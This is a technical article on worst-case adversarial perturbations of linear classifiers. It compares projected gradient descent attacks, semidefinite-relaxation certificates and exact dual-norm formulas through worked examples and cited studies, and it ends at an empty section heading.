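# Convex relaxations versus projected gradient descent for worst-case adversarial perturbations of linear classifiers

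## The worst-case problem and the two kinds of answer

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. It takes a weighted sum of an input's features, adds a constant, and assigns the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Spam filters and credit-scoring rules often have this form. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, chosen to make a classifier err. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through.

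The worst-case problem is to find the most harm that a change to the input can do when the size of the change is limited. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a damaging change, so its answer is the damage done by an actual permitted change. A convex relaxation solves an easier problem in which the adversary has more freedom than in reality, so its answer is an upper bound on the damage. The true worst case lies between the two.

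### The adversary's problem

The classifier's score is $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b$, where $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\phi(x)$ is a list of features, which may be the raw inputs or fixed functions of them. A classifier that takes the sign of a polynomial is therefore a linear classifier in a larger space whose coordinates are products of the inputs, a fact used in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019).

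The margin of an example with true label $y$ is $y f(x)$, and a negative margin means an error. The clean margin $m$ is the margin on the unperturbed input. The adversary adds a perturbation $z$ from a perturbation set $S$, usually a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in one of three norms. The $\ell_\infty$ ball lets each coordinate change by up to $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of $z$ to $\varepsilon$, and the $\ell_1$ ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to $\varepsilon$. These sets differ greatly in size at equal $\varepsilon$. For an image of 784 pixels, the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball lie at Euclidean distance $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon = 28\varepsilon$ from its center.

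The attack value of a perturbation is the amount by which it lowers the margin, and the adversary wants the largest one:

$$a(z) = y f(x) - y f(x+z), \qquad a^\star = \max_{z \in S} a(z).$$

An attack succeeds when $a(z) > m$. The usual assumption is that the adversary knows the weights.

The rest of this section uses a small example with two inputs, features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, and all weights equal to 1, so that $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 + b$. The clean input is $(0,0)$ with label +1, and each coordinate may change by at most 1. The clean margin is then $b$, and the attack value is $a(z) = -(z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2)$. Its maximum over the square $[-1,1]^2$ is 1, attained for instance at $z = (-1,-1)$.

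Whoever trains the classifier faces a larger problem with the adversary's problem inside it. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) sets it out for linear classifiers on raw inputs. In the notation used here, with $n$ training examples, it reads

$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{z_i \in S} \; \ell\big(y_i f(x_i + z_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the margin rises. The inner maximum attacks each example, and the outer minimum picks the weights that suffer least. Because $\ell$ falls with the margin, the perturbation with the highest attack value is also the one with the highest loss. The sum after the inner maximum is the robust training objective.

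### Searching for an attack

PGD starts at some point of $S$, takes a step that raises the attack value, and returns to the nearest point of $S$ if the step has left it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient:

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(z^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla a(z^t))\big).$$

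Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ is the projection, which maps a point to the nearest point of $S$. They state the update for the loss rather than the attack value, but the signs agree when the loss is smooth and strictly decreasing. The word "descent" fits because the method descends on the negative of the quantity it raises. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, derives the sign in the update by replacing the objective with its tangent at the current point and maximising that over a small box around the point. The best move shifts every coordinate by the full step, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient in that coordinate. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the natural step follows the gradient itself.

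Both projections are cheap:

$$\ell_\infty:\;\; \Pi_S(z)_i = \min\{\varepsilon, \max\{-\varepsilon, z_i\}\}, \qquad \ell_2:\;\; \Pi_S(z) = z \cdot \min\{1,\, \varepsilon/\lVert z \rVert_2\}.$$

The first clips each coordinate separately. The second shrinks the whole vector until it fits, or leaves it unchanged if it already does. For images, pixel values must also stay in their valid range, so Chan's version clips them to it.

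In the example, the gradient at $z = (0,0)$ is $(-1,-1)$. One signed step of size 1 moves $z$ to $(-1,-1)$, where the attack value is 1.

That number is a lower bound on $a^\star$ because the perturbation is permitted, and the maximum over all permitted perturbations is at least as large as the value at any one of them. The maximum is in fact 1, but the run doesn't show this, because PGD uses only the gradients along its own path and can stop at a low peak when $a$ has several. Therefore, when an attack fails, a successful perturbation may still exist.

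Repeated failures to find an adversarial example are stronger evidence of robustness than a single failure, but they still don't prove it. Mądry and colleagues attacked neural networks, which stack layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear functions between them. For several test images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final loss values fell in a narrow band, with no outliers. They take this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, but concede that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss may exist. Less thorough testing has a poor record. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that one set of new attacks defeated seven defences from a single 2018 machine-learning conference.

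### Bounding every attack

An upper bound on $a^\star$ must hold for every allowed perturbation, including those nobody has tried. Relaxations provide one by enlarging the set of candidates until the maximisation problem becomes convex, so that every local maximum is also a global maximum. Because the larger set contains all the original candidates, its maximum is at least $a^\star$.

*Semidefinite Relaxation of Quadratic Optimization Problems* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2010) lays out the lifting step, the standard enlargement for quadratic problems. If the attack value is quadratic, $a(z) = c^\top z + z^\top A z$, its second term equals $\mathrm{Tr}(A\,zz^\top)$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the diagonal entries of a matrix. The attack value is therefore linear in the entries of $z$ and of the matrix $zz^\top$. Lifting treats this matrix as a variable, $Z$. The limits also become linear,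 with $|z_i| \le \varepsilon$ turning into $Z_{ii} \le \varepsilon^2$ and the $\ell_2$ limit into $\mathrm{Tr}(Z) \le \varepsilon^2$.

All the difficulty now sits in the requirement $Z = zz^\top$. An equivalent way to write it is

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & z^\top \\ z & Z \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(M) = 1.$$

The symbol $\succeq 0$ means that $M$ is positive semidefinite: it has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This condition is convex, but the rank condition, which forces every row of $M$ to be a multiple of the first, is not. The relaxation drops only the rank condition, leaving a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimizes a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices. Solvers can find its global optimum to any desired accuracy, but the program can be large. With 784 inputs, $Z$ has 307,720 distinct entries.

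Every real perturbation still has its place in the relaxed problem, with $Z = zz^\top$, so the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on $a^\star$. In the example the bound takes one line. Put $v = (1,1,1)$ into the condition on $M$:

$$1 + Z_{11} + Z_{22} + 2(z_1 + z_2 + Z_{12}) \ge 0.$$

Rearranging gives an upper bound of $\tfrac12(1 + Z_{11} + Z_{22})$ on the relaxed attack value $-(z_1 + z_2 + Z_{12})$. Since $Z_{11}$ and $Z_{22}$ are at most 1, the value never exceeds $\tfrac32$. The rank-two matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $-\tfrac12$ everywhere else attains this maximum.

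The relaxation gives 1.5, while the true value is 1. Its rank-two matrix is the average of two rank-one matrices, one for the perturbation $(0.37, -1.37)$ and one for $(-1.37, 0.37)$. Each perturbation exceeds the limit in one coordinate and stays well within it in the other. The relaxed problem allows their average because it applies the limit only to the average of the squares in each coordinate, which is exactly 1. Moment relaxations extend this view of $Z$ as a table of averages to higher-degree products.

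If the solver returns a matrix $M$ of rank one, its $z$ is a real perturbation that attains the bound, and both numbers are exact. Otherwise, rounding can turn $M$ into a permitted perturbation, for instance by using its leading eigenvector. The rounded point is a candidate attack, just like a point from PGD.

The optimum of the relaxed problem, or any value above it, is a valid ceiling, but the value of a matrix from an unfinished run may be too low. Every SDP has a dual minimisation problem, and the dual's value at *any* feasible point is a valid ceiling. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this to compute a bound at each step of training without solving an SDP to the end. The vector $(1,1,1)$ above gave a ceiling by hand in the same way.

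### Three verdicts

Let $L$ be the best attack value that any search has found and $U$ the upper bound from a relaxation, so that $L \le a^\star \le U$. Comparing $L$ and $U$ with the clean margin $m$ gives three possible cases.

- **Attack found**, if $L > m$. The perturbation is in hand, and anyone can check it by computing one score.
- **Certificate found**, if $U \le m$. No permitted perturbation causes an error, including those that future attackers may think of.
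- **Undecided**, if $L \le m < U$.

In the example, $L = 1$ and $U = 1.5$. With $b = 0.8$, the attack $(-1,-1)$ succeeds because it lowers the score to −0.2. With $b = 2$, the relaxation certifies the classifier. With $b = 1.2$, neither method settles whether the classifier is safe. It is safe, since its lowest score over the square is 0.2, but from $L$ and $U$ alone one could not tell this case from one in which PGD had missed an attack of value 1.4. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, notes that, in general, a poor certificate can result from a loose bound or from a real weakness that no attack has yet found.

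The undecided zone can be wide in practice. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, measured it for a neural network under $\ell_2$ attacks. The network's accuracy on perturbed inputs was at most 77.4%, because PGD made it misclassify the rest. A relaxation based on linear programming certified only 20.9%, which left more than half of the test inputs undecided. A leading branch-and-bound verifier, which splits the problem into many smaller ones, certified 67.2% before it ran out of time. Chiu and Zhang's low-rank version of an SDP relaxation certified 76.2%. Since the network was the same throughout, a low certified accuracy may be due more to the certifier than to the classifier.

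Awasthi and colleagues prove that, given a suitable optimisation routine, an algorithm can avoid the "undecided" verdict. For some factor $\gamma \ge 1$, it always either finds an adversarial example within radius $\gamma\delta$ or certifies that none exists within radius $\delta$. But when $\gamma$ is above 1, the example it finds may lie outside the original ball, and then it does not show that the classifier fails at radius $\delta$.

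### The directions swap in a minimisation

The discussion so far has been about maximisation. In a minimisation problem, the value at any feasible point is at or above the true minimum, and the optimal value of a relaxation is at or below it.

| Task | A permitted candidate gives | The relaxation's optimum gives |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the attack value | lower bound | upper bound |
| Minimise the margin over $S$ | upper bound | lower bound |
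| Minimise the size of a successful perturbation | upper bound | lower bound |
| Minimise a training loss | upper bound | lower bound |

The second and third rows are other ways to pose the same attack. Chiu and Zhang use the second and Zhang uses the third, so their certificates are lower bounds, but they serve the same purpose as $U$. The two papers by Raghunathan and colleagues maximise, but they subtract the correct class's score from the incorrect one's, so a *positive* margin in those papers indicates an error.

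The last row is a different task. In training the unknown is the weight vector, and PGD now takes steps in $w$. Yang, Liu and Pehlevan (2024), in *Convex Relaxation for Solving Large-Margin Classifiers in Hyperbolic Space*, write the relation as $p^\star \le f^\star \le \hat f$. Here $f^\star$ is the lowest possible loss, $p^\star$ is the relaxation's value, and $\hat f$ is the loss of a classifier recovered from the relaxed solution by rounding. The loss of a classifier trained by PGD also sits on the right-hand side. The distance between the two ends is the optimality gap, which they report in relative form as

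$$\eta = \frac{|\hat f - p^\star|}{1 + |p^\star| + |\hat f|}.$$

A gap near zero proves that the recovered classifier is close to optimal for that training loss. It does not certify robustness, because the loss may not include an adversary.

Robust training minimises, over the weights $w$, a loss that is maximised over perturbations. If PGD does the inner maximisation, the loss it finds for a given $w$ is at or below the true robust loss of that $w$, which is itself at or above the optimum. The PGD loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the optimum. Raghunathan and colleagues, in their paper on certified defences, warn that an optimiser minimising an underestimate will drift towards weights where the underestimate is worst, giving classifiers that defeat only the attack used in training. If the inner problem uses a relaxation's upper bound instead, the optimiser is pushed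 away from weights where the bound's error is large.

### When the two methods compete

The choice between PGD and a relaxation matters only when the problem is not convex. Even with a linear score, convexity depends on the objective, the perturbation set and the features.

With a convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss, the robust training objective is convex in $w$ for any fixed features, because each perturbed example contributes a convex function of $w$ and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in the inner problem. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, separate data in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits tree-like data. Their objective contains a quadratic term with a negative coefficient, so training is non-convex even without an adversary.

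The perturbation set matters once the features include products. *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Park and Boyd, 2017) lists the quadratic problems that have efficient exact solutions, including every problem with a single quadratic constraint, convex or not. This guarantee covers the $\ell_2$ ball, which is a single quadratic constraint, but not the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which needs one for each coordinate. If the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 replaces the square in the example, the same one-line argument gives a ceiling of $\tfrac12(1 + \mathrm{Tr}(Z)) \le 1$. The perturbation $(-1, 0)$ attains 1, so the gap of one half disappears although the classifier has not changed.

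With raw inputs as features, the attack value is $-y\,w^\top z$. Because this is linear in $z$ and all three balls are convex, a suitable run of PGD and an exact convex solver reach the same value, which a closed formula also gives directly.

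## Checking first for an exact formula

For a linear classifier on raw inputs, the most a perturbation in a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can change the score is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights. Computing this takes one pass over the weights, far less work than a search or a relaxation. Similar formulas exist for several variants of the problem, so it makes sense to look for one first.

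### The dual-norm formula

With raw inputs, the attack value is $a(z) = -y\,w^\top z$. The dual norm $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the largest value that $w^\top z$ can take when $\lVert z\rVert \le 1$. Enlarging the ball to radius $\varepsilon$ multiplies that maximum by $\varepsilon$. The sign of $y$ makes no difference, because the ball contains $-z$ whenever it contains $z$. Therefore

$$a^\star = \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_*.$$

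This would be of little use if the dual norm were itself hard to find, but for the three usual balls it takes a line each. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball,

$$-y\,w^\top z \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|z_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

and moving every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction turns both inequalities into equalities. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, with equality when $z$ points along $-yw$. For the $\ell_1$ ball, the middle sum is at most the largest $|w_i|$ times $\sum_i |z_i|$, so the adversary does best to spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight.

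For example, a classifier with weights $w = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and constant $-0.5$ has margin $3 - 1 + 1 - 0.5 = 2.5$ on the input $(1, 1, 2)$ with label +1. A perturbation can change the predicted label once the radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2.5/\lVert w\rVert_*$.

| Ball | Worst attack value | Worst perturbation | Dual norm in the example | Label flips at radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | $z_i = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ | 4.5 | 0.556 |
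| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $z = -\varepsilon y\,w/\lVert w\rVert_2$ | 3.20 | 0.781 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)$ at the largest weight $j$, 0 elsewhere | 3 | 0.833 |

At radius 0.556, the $\ell_\infty$ attack moves the input to $(0.444, 1.556, 1.444)$, where the score is zero. The $\ell_1$ attack changes only the first coordinate, from 1 to 0.167.

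Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, give the worst perturbation for general $\ell_p$ balls. With $q = p/(p-1)$, it is

$$z_i = -\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\left(\frac{|w_i|}{\lVert w\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

The formula is derived for the first-order approximation of any differentiable classifier, which is exact when the classifier is linear. If a weight is zero, the adversary can change that coordinate in any allowed way without affecting the classifier's output. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) allows for this in a robust training problem by replacing the sign function with any subgradient of the $\ell_1$ norm.

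The flip radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, a ratio that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a normalised margin. Multiplying the weights and the constant in the example by 8 raises the margin to 20, but also multiplies the dual norms by 8. The three radii stay the same, so a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness.

The formula also holds when the features are linear functions of the inputs. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) study a linear classifier with weights $u$ on features $Wx$, where $W$ projects the input to fewer dimensions. Its weights on the raw input are $W^\top u$, and the dual norm of that vector gives exact certificates. They argue that a sparse $W$ makes this norm smaller and the certified radius larger, but the radius grows only if the margin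 shrinks by a smaller proportion than the norm.

### What PGD and a relaxation add

If they work properly, convex relaxations and projected gradient descent give the same answer as the exact formula for a linear classifier. The gradient of the attack value is $-yw$ everywhere, so one signed step from $z = 0$ with step size at least $\varepsilon$, clipped to the $\ell_\infty$ ball, reaches the worst perturbation, $z_i = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. Chan obtains the signed step by maximising a tangent to the attack value, which is exact here because the attack value is linear.

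For other convex sets PGD may need more steps, but it can't get stuck. Let $z^\star$ be a worst perturbation, and let each step add $-\alpha y w$ and then project. The nearest-point property of the projection gives

$$2\alpha\big(a^\star - a(z^{t+1})\big) \;\le\; \lVert z^t - z^\star\rVert_2^2 - \lVert z^{t+1} - z^\star\rVert_2^2.$$

No step lowers the attack value, so summing over $T$ steps yields

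$$a^\star - a(z^T) \;\le\; \frac{\lVert z^0 - z^\star\rVert_2^2}{2\alpha T}.$$

The bound holds for every positive step size, and larger steps only improve it.

The semidefinite relaxation gives the same value as the formula. The attack value has no quadratic term, so the matrix $Z$ doesn't appear in the objective. Positive semidefiniteness and the relaxed norm constraints imply $z_i^2 \le Z_{ii} \le \varepsilon^2$ for the $\ell_\infty$ ball and $\lVert z\rVert_2^2 \le \mathrm{Tr}(Z) \le \varepsilon^2$ for the $\ell_2$ ball. In both cases $z$ stays in the original ball, so the relaxation can't increase the attack value. The solver would have to optimize over the whole matrix $Z$ just to compute a norm of the weights.

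The same contrast appears in the factor $\gamma$ by which an efficient algorithm may have to enlarge the ball. Awasthi and colleagues achieve $\gamma = 1$ for linear classifiers on raw inputs under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but only $\gamma$ of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for degree-two polynomials in $n$ inputs.

### How PGD can still fall short

PGD's guarantee assumes enough steps, a step that suits the ball and a usable gradient. All three can go wrong even on this problem.

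In the example with an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.6, the worst attack value is 2.7, so an attack exists. After 40 steps of size 0.01 from the clean input, signed PGD has moved each coordinate by only 0.4. Its attack value is then 1.8, and the classifier looks safe. The attack first succeeds at step 56. From a random starting point, a coordinate may have to cross the whole ball, so reaching the worst perturbation can take 120 steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) lists too few iterations and unsuitable step sizes among the common causes of failed attacks.

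A mismatch between the step and the ball is harder to notice, because the run converges. Some statements of PGD, including the one in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), pair the signed step with either the $\ell_\infty$ or the $\ell_2$ ball. On the $\ell_2$ ball, signed steps settle in the direction of $-y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ instead of $-yw$. In the example, this lowers the attack value from $3.20\varepsilon$ to $4.5\varepsilon/\sqrt{3} = 2.60\varepsilon$, so the attack misses every error at radii between 0.781 and 0.962.

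Such a run can also move from a good perturbation to a worse one, so the result depends on which point the software returns. *Indicators of Attack Failure* found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had caused a misclassification.

The third problem comes from climbing the training loss instead of the attack value. For the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is

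$$-\frac{y\,w}{1 + e^{m}},$$

where $m$ is now the margin at the current point. It has the right direction, but its length shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.076 at margin 2.5 and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at margin 20. In the original example, a plain gradient step with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves the input by 0.024. In the version with weights and constant multiplied by 8, it moves the input by $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and a thousand steps cover about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The label flips at distance 0.781 in both.

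Signed steps don't depend on the gradient's length, so they keep working until the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens at a margin of about 17 if the software computes the factor as one minus the predicted probability, because that probability rounds to 1. The hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$ is already flat above a margin of 1, so with it PGD would never leave the clean input in the original example.

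The simplest remedy is to run gradient ascent on the attack value, whose gradient is $-yw$ at every margin. Dividing the gradient by its length also works, unless the gradient is already zero. A third option is to rescale the scores before computing the loss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports a neural network for small colour images on which the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

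Yu and colleagues analyse the rounding error relative to the size of the gradient. They divide the scores by the gap between the two largest, then multiply by a factor chosen to minimise that error. An earlier method used a factor of 1, which with two classes amounts to computing the logistic gradient at margin 1, where its sigmoid term is 0.27, well above zero.

Even someone who only cares about neural networks can use the formula to test attack code. Running the code on a linear classifier and comparing the result with $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ would expose every failure described above.

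### Pixel limits

The valid range of each pixel cuts off part of the ball. Let $r_i$ be the room that coordinate $i$ has in the harmful direction. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball the answer is still a sum:

$$a^\star = \sum_i |w_i|\,\min(\varepsilon, r_i).$$

For the $\ell_1$ ball, the adversary uses the budget on the coordinate with the largest weight until that coordinate reaches its limit, then moves to the next largest. For the $\ell_2$ ball, each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches its limit, and a sort finds the right proportion. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives algorithms for such attacks that take on the order of $d \log d$ operations for $d$ coordinates.

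Suppose every input in the example must stay between 0.5 and 2. The adversary wants to lower the first input, raise the second and lower the third, and can now move them by at most 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The flip radius then rises from 0.556 to 0.667 for $\ell_\infty$, from 0.781 to 1.02 for $\ell_2$ and from 0.833 to 1.5 for $\ell_1$. The $\ell_1$ radius rises most because, without the bounds, the $\ell_1$ attack changed only one coordinate. *Mind the box* (2021) makes the same point about images, where the usual radius is 12 for $\ell_1$, much larger than the 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$.

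When no valid input lies on the decision boundary, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses the corner of the box nearest to the boundary, where each coordinate is at its most harmful limit. If the margin at that corner is positive, no valid input causes an error, however large the perturbation. In the example, the corner is $(0.5, 2, 0.5)$ and its margin is $-0.75$, so an error is possible.

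PGD still converges with pixel limits if it projects onto the intersection of the ball and the limits. Projecting onto the ball and then clipping is equivalent only for $\ell_\infty$. With an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1.6 in the example, the worst attack value is 2.55, which is enough to cause an error. PGD with step size 0.1 that projects and then clips settles at $(-0.5, 0.9, 0)$, with attack value 2.4. At each step, the projection uses part of the budget on movement in the first coordinate that clipping then removes.

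### At most k changed coordinates

Another kind of adversary may change at most $k$ coordinates, each by at most $\varepsilon$ and within its pixel limits. Changing coordinate $i$ does at most $|w_i|\min(\varepsilon, r_i)$ of harm, and the worst attack changes the $k$ coordinates with the largest values. Without pixel limits, the example flips at radius 0.833 for $k = 1$, 0.625 for $k = 2$ and 0.556 for $k = 3$.

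This set isn't convex, so PGD loses its guarantee, although the formula remains exact. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives the projection, which clips every entry to its limits and then keeps only the $k$ entries whose removal would move the point farthest. For example, with $k = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and a start at $(0, 0.6, 0)$, a gradient step of size 0.1 gives $(-0.3, 0.7, -0.05)$, and the projection returns $(0, 0.6, 0)$. PGD stays there with attack value 0.6, although changing the first coordinate instead would give 1.8.

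### Many classes

A multiclass linear classifier has a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let $c$ be the true class and $g_j$ its lead over rival $j$ on the clean input. The contest between $c$ and $j$ is a binary problem with weights $w_c - w_j$ and margin $g_j$, so rival $j$ can overtake when $\varepsilon\lVert w_c - w_j\rVert_* > g_j$. An error needs only one successful rival, and the flip radius is

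$$\min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j}{\lVert w_c - w_j\rVert_*}.$$

Hein and Andriushchenko obtain this as a special case of a bound for differentiable classifiers, and note that linear classifiers attain it.

An exact attack has to check every other class, because the one with the second-highest score doesn't always need the smallest perturbation to overtake the predicted class. Suppose that class A trails by 2 with weight difference $(1, 1)$, and class B trails by 3 with weight difference $(2, 0)$. Class A overtakes at radius 1 for $\ell_\infty$, 1.41 for $\ell_2$ and 2 for $\ell_1$. Class B overtakes at 1.5 for all three, so it needs the smaller perturbation for $\ell_1$.

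Attacks on multiclass models often maximise the cross-entropy loss instead, which for true class $c$ is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq c} e^{-(\text{lead of } c \text{ over } j)}\Big).$$

With two classes, the sum has one term, so the loss is highest exactly where the margin is lowest. With more classes, the loss can rise because the scores of several wrong classes each get a little closer to the correct class's score, even if none exceeds it.

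A classifier with four classes and one input shows the difference. Let $z$ range over $[-1, 1]$. The true class leads rival A by $0.9 - z$, and leads rivals B and C by $1.1 + z$ each. Moving to $z = 1$ causes an error, because A then leads the true class by 0.1, while at $z = -1$ the true class still leads every rival by at least 0.1. But the cross-entropy loss is 1.08 at $z = -1$ and only 0.85 at $z = 1$. The loss is therefore highest at a point that is classified correctly, and PGD on the loss from the clean input ends at that same point.

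*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) makes this argument against the signed gradient step on the cross-entropy and recommends attacking each pair of classes separately.

Maximising the cross-entropy is also harder. The loss is convex in $z$, so over an $\ell_\infty$ ball a maximum lies at one of the $2^d$ corners. For a linear function, the sign of each weight determines the matching coordinate of that corner. For a sum of exponentials with different weights, the best move in one coordinate depends on the others, so the coordinates can't be chosen separately.

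Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, find a closed form for the worst-case multiclass hinge loss, with one dual norm per rival class, but only an upper bound for the worst-case cross-entropy. Their bound reduces each lead by the most that an adversary could reduce it, $\varepsilon\lVert w_c - w_j\rVert_*$, as if the adversary could use a different perturbation against each rival. In the four-class example, the bound is 1.36 and the true maximum is 1.08.

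### Other learning problems with a formula

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) collects solutions to the adversary's problem for a range of models. An earlier version was titled *On Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness*.

| Learning problem | Loss | Limit on the perturbation | Solution given |
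|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Squared | Any norm | Closed form |
| Linear classification | Logistic or hinge | Any norm | Closed form |
| Two-layer network | Logistic | Any norm | Difference of convex functions |
| Gaussian graphical model | Log-likelihood | $\ell_2$ | One-dimensional dual |
| Gaussian graphical model | Log-likelihood | $\ell_\infty$ | SDP |
| Matrix completion | Squared | Euclidean or per entry | Closed form |
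| Max-margin matrix completion | Hinge | Euclidean | Sorting |
| Max-margin matrix completion | Hinge | Per entry | Closed form |

The closed forms for regression and classification all use the dual norm. In regression, the adversary pushes the prediction further from the target, so a clean error of $r$ becomes an absolute error of $|r| + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. For two-layer networks, Maurya and colleagues propose a method that splits the objective into two convex functions and improves the solution iteratively. They describe it as globally convergent, which generally means that it converges from any starting point to a stationary point, though that point may not be the worst perturbation.

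A Gaussian graphical model uses a positive definite matrix $\Omega$ to describe which variables depend directly on each other. The adversary chooses a perturbation $z$ to maximise $(x+z)^\top \Omega (x+z)$, which is convex, so a local maximum need not be global. The problem is still tractable under an $\ell_2$ limit, which imposes only one quadratic constraint. The solution is $z = (\mu I - \Omega)^{-1}\Omega x$, and a one-dimensional search finds $\mu$.

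Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, Maurya and colleagues lift the problem to an SDP and take the perturbation from the last column of the solution. As with other such relaxations, the optimum is in general only an upper bound. When $x = 0$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\Omega$ is a $3 \times 3$ matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $-0.4$ elsewhere, the true maximum is 3.8, at $z = (1, 1, -1)$ for instance, while the SDP gives 4.2. The perturbation in its last column has an objective value of at most 2.1. The SDP is therefore not exact, though the one-dimensional dual is.

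The experiments tested the trained models on new kinds of data, not on attacks. One classifier was trained to separate photographs of Hungarian pointers from lions, then tested on Siamese cats and tigers. With the logistic loss, training on worst-case $\ell_2$ perturbations raised accuracy from 49.8% to 56.8%, only 2.3 percentage points above the 54.5% that always answering "tiger" would have scored.

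The running times are more informative. Training with the closed form took 21.8 seconds, while ordinary training took 22.7 seconds. On the 171-variable graphical model, the one-dimensional dual raised the training time from 5.1 to 5.8 seconds, and the SDP raised it from 4.6 to 8.7 seconds.

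## Searching with projected gradient descent when no formula exists

The exact formula works because the attack value is a single linear function of the perturbation. It doesn't apply when one perturbation has to fool several linear classifiers, or when a classifier's features are products of inputs. Both problems are non-convex, so PGD can stop at a perturbation much weaker than the worst case.

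### One perturbation against several classifiers

A defender can train several linear classifiers and pick one at random for each input. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an adversary can make either of two linear classifiers wrong on every input, but choosing between them by coin toss still gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

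Let $p_i$ be the probability that the defender picks classifier $i$, and $m_i(z)$ that classifier's margin after the perturbation $z$. The adversary doesn't know which classifier the defender will pick, and wants the highest probability of an error:

$$\max_{z \in S} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \,\mathbf{1}[m_i(z) < 0].$$

The formula gives the worst-case perturbation for any single linear classifier. For several classifiers, the sum of their 0-1 losses is flat except for jumps at the decision boundaries, so it has no useful gradient.

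Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, solve the problem exactly by dividing the input space into regions. Within a region, every classifier gives a fixed label, so the error probability is constant. Each region is convex because linear inequalities define it. A convex quadratic program can therefore find the shortest perturbation that reaches a given region, and the adversary picks the region with the highest error probability among those within radius $\varepsilon$. With $k$ classes and $n$ classifiers, there are up to $k^n$ programs to solve. This takes polynomial time if $n$ is constant, but the number of programs grows from 32 for five binary classifiers to about $10^{15}$ for fifty.

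### How hard the general problem is

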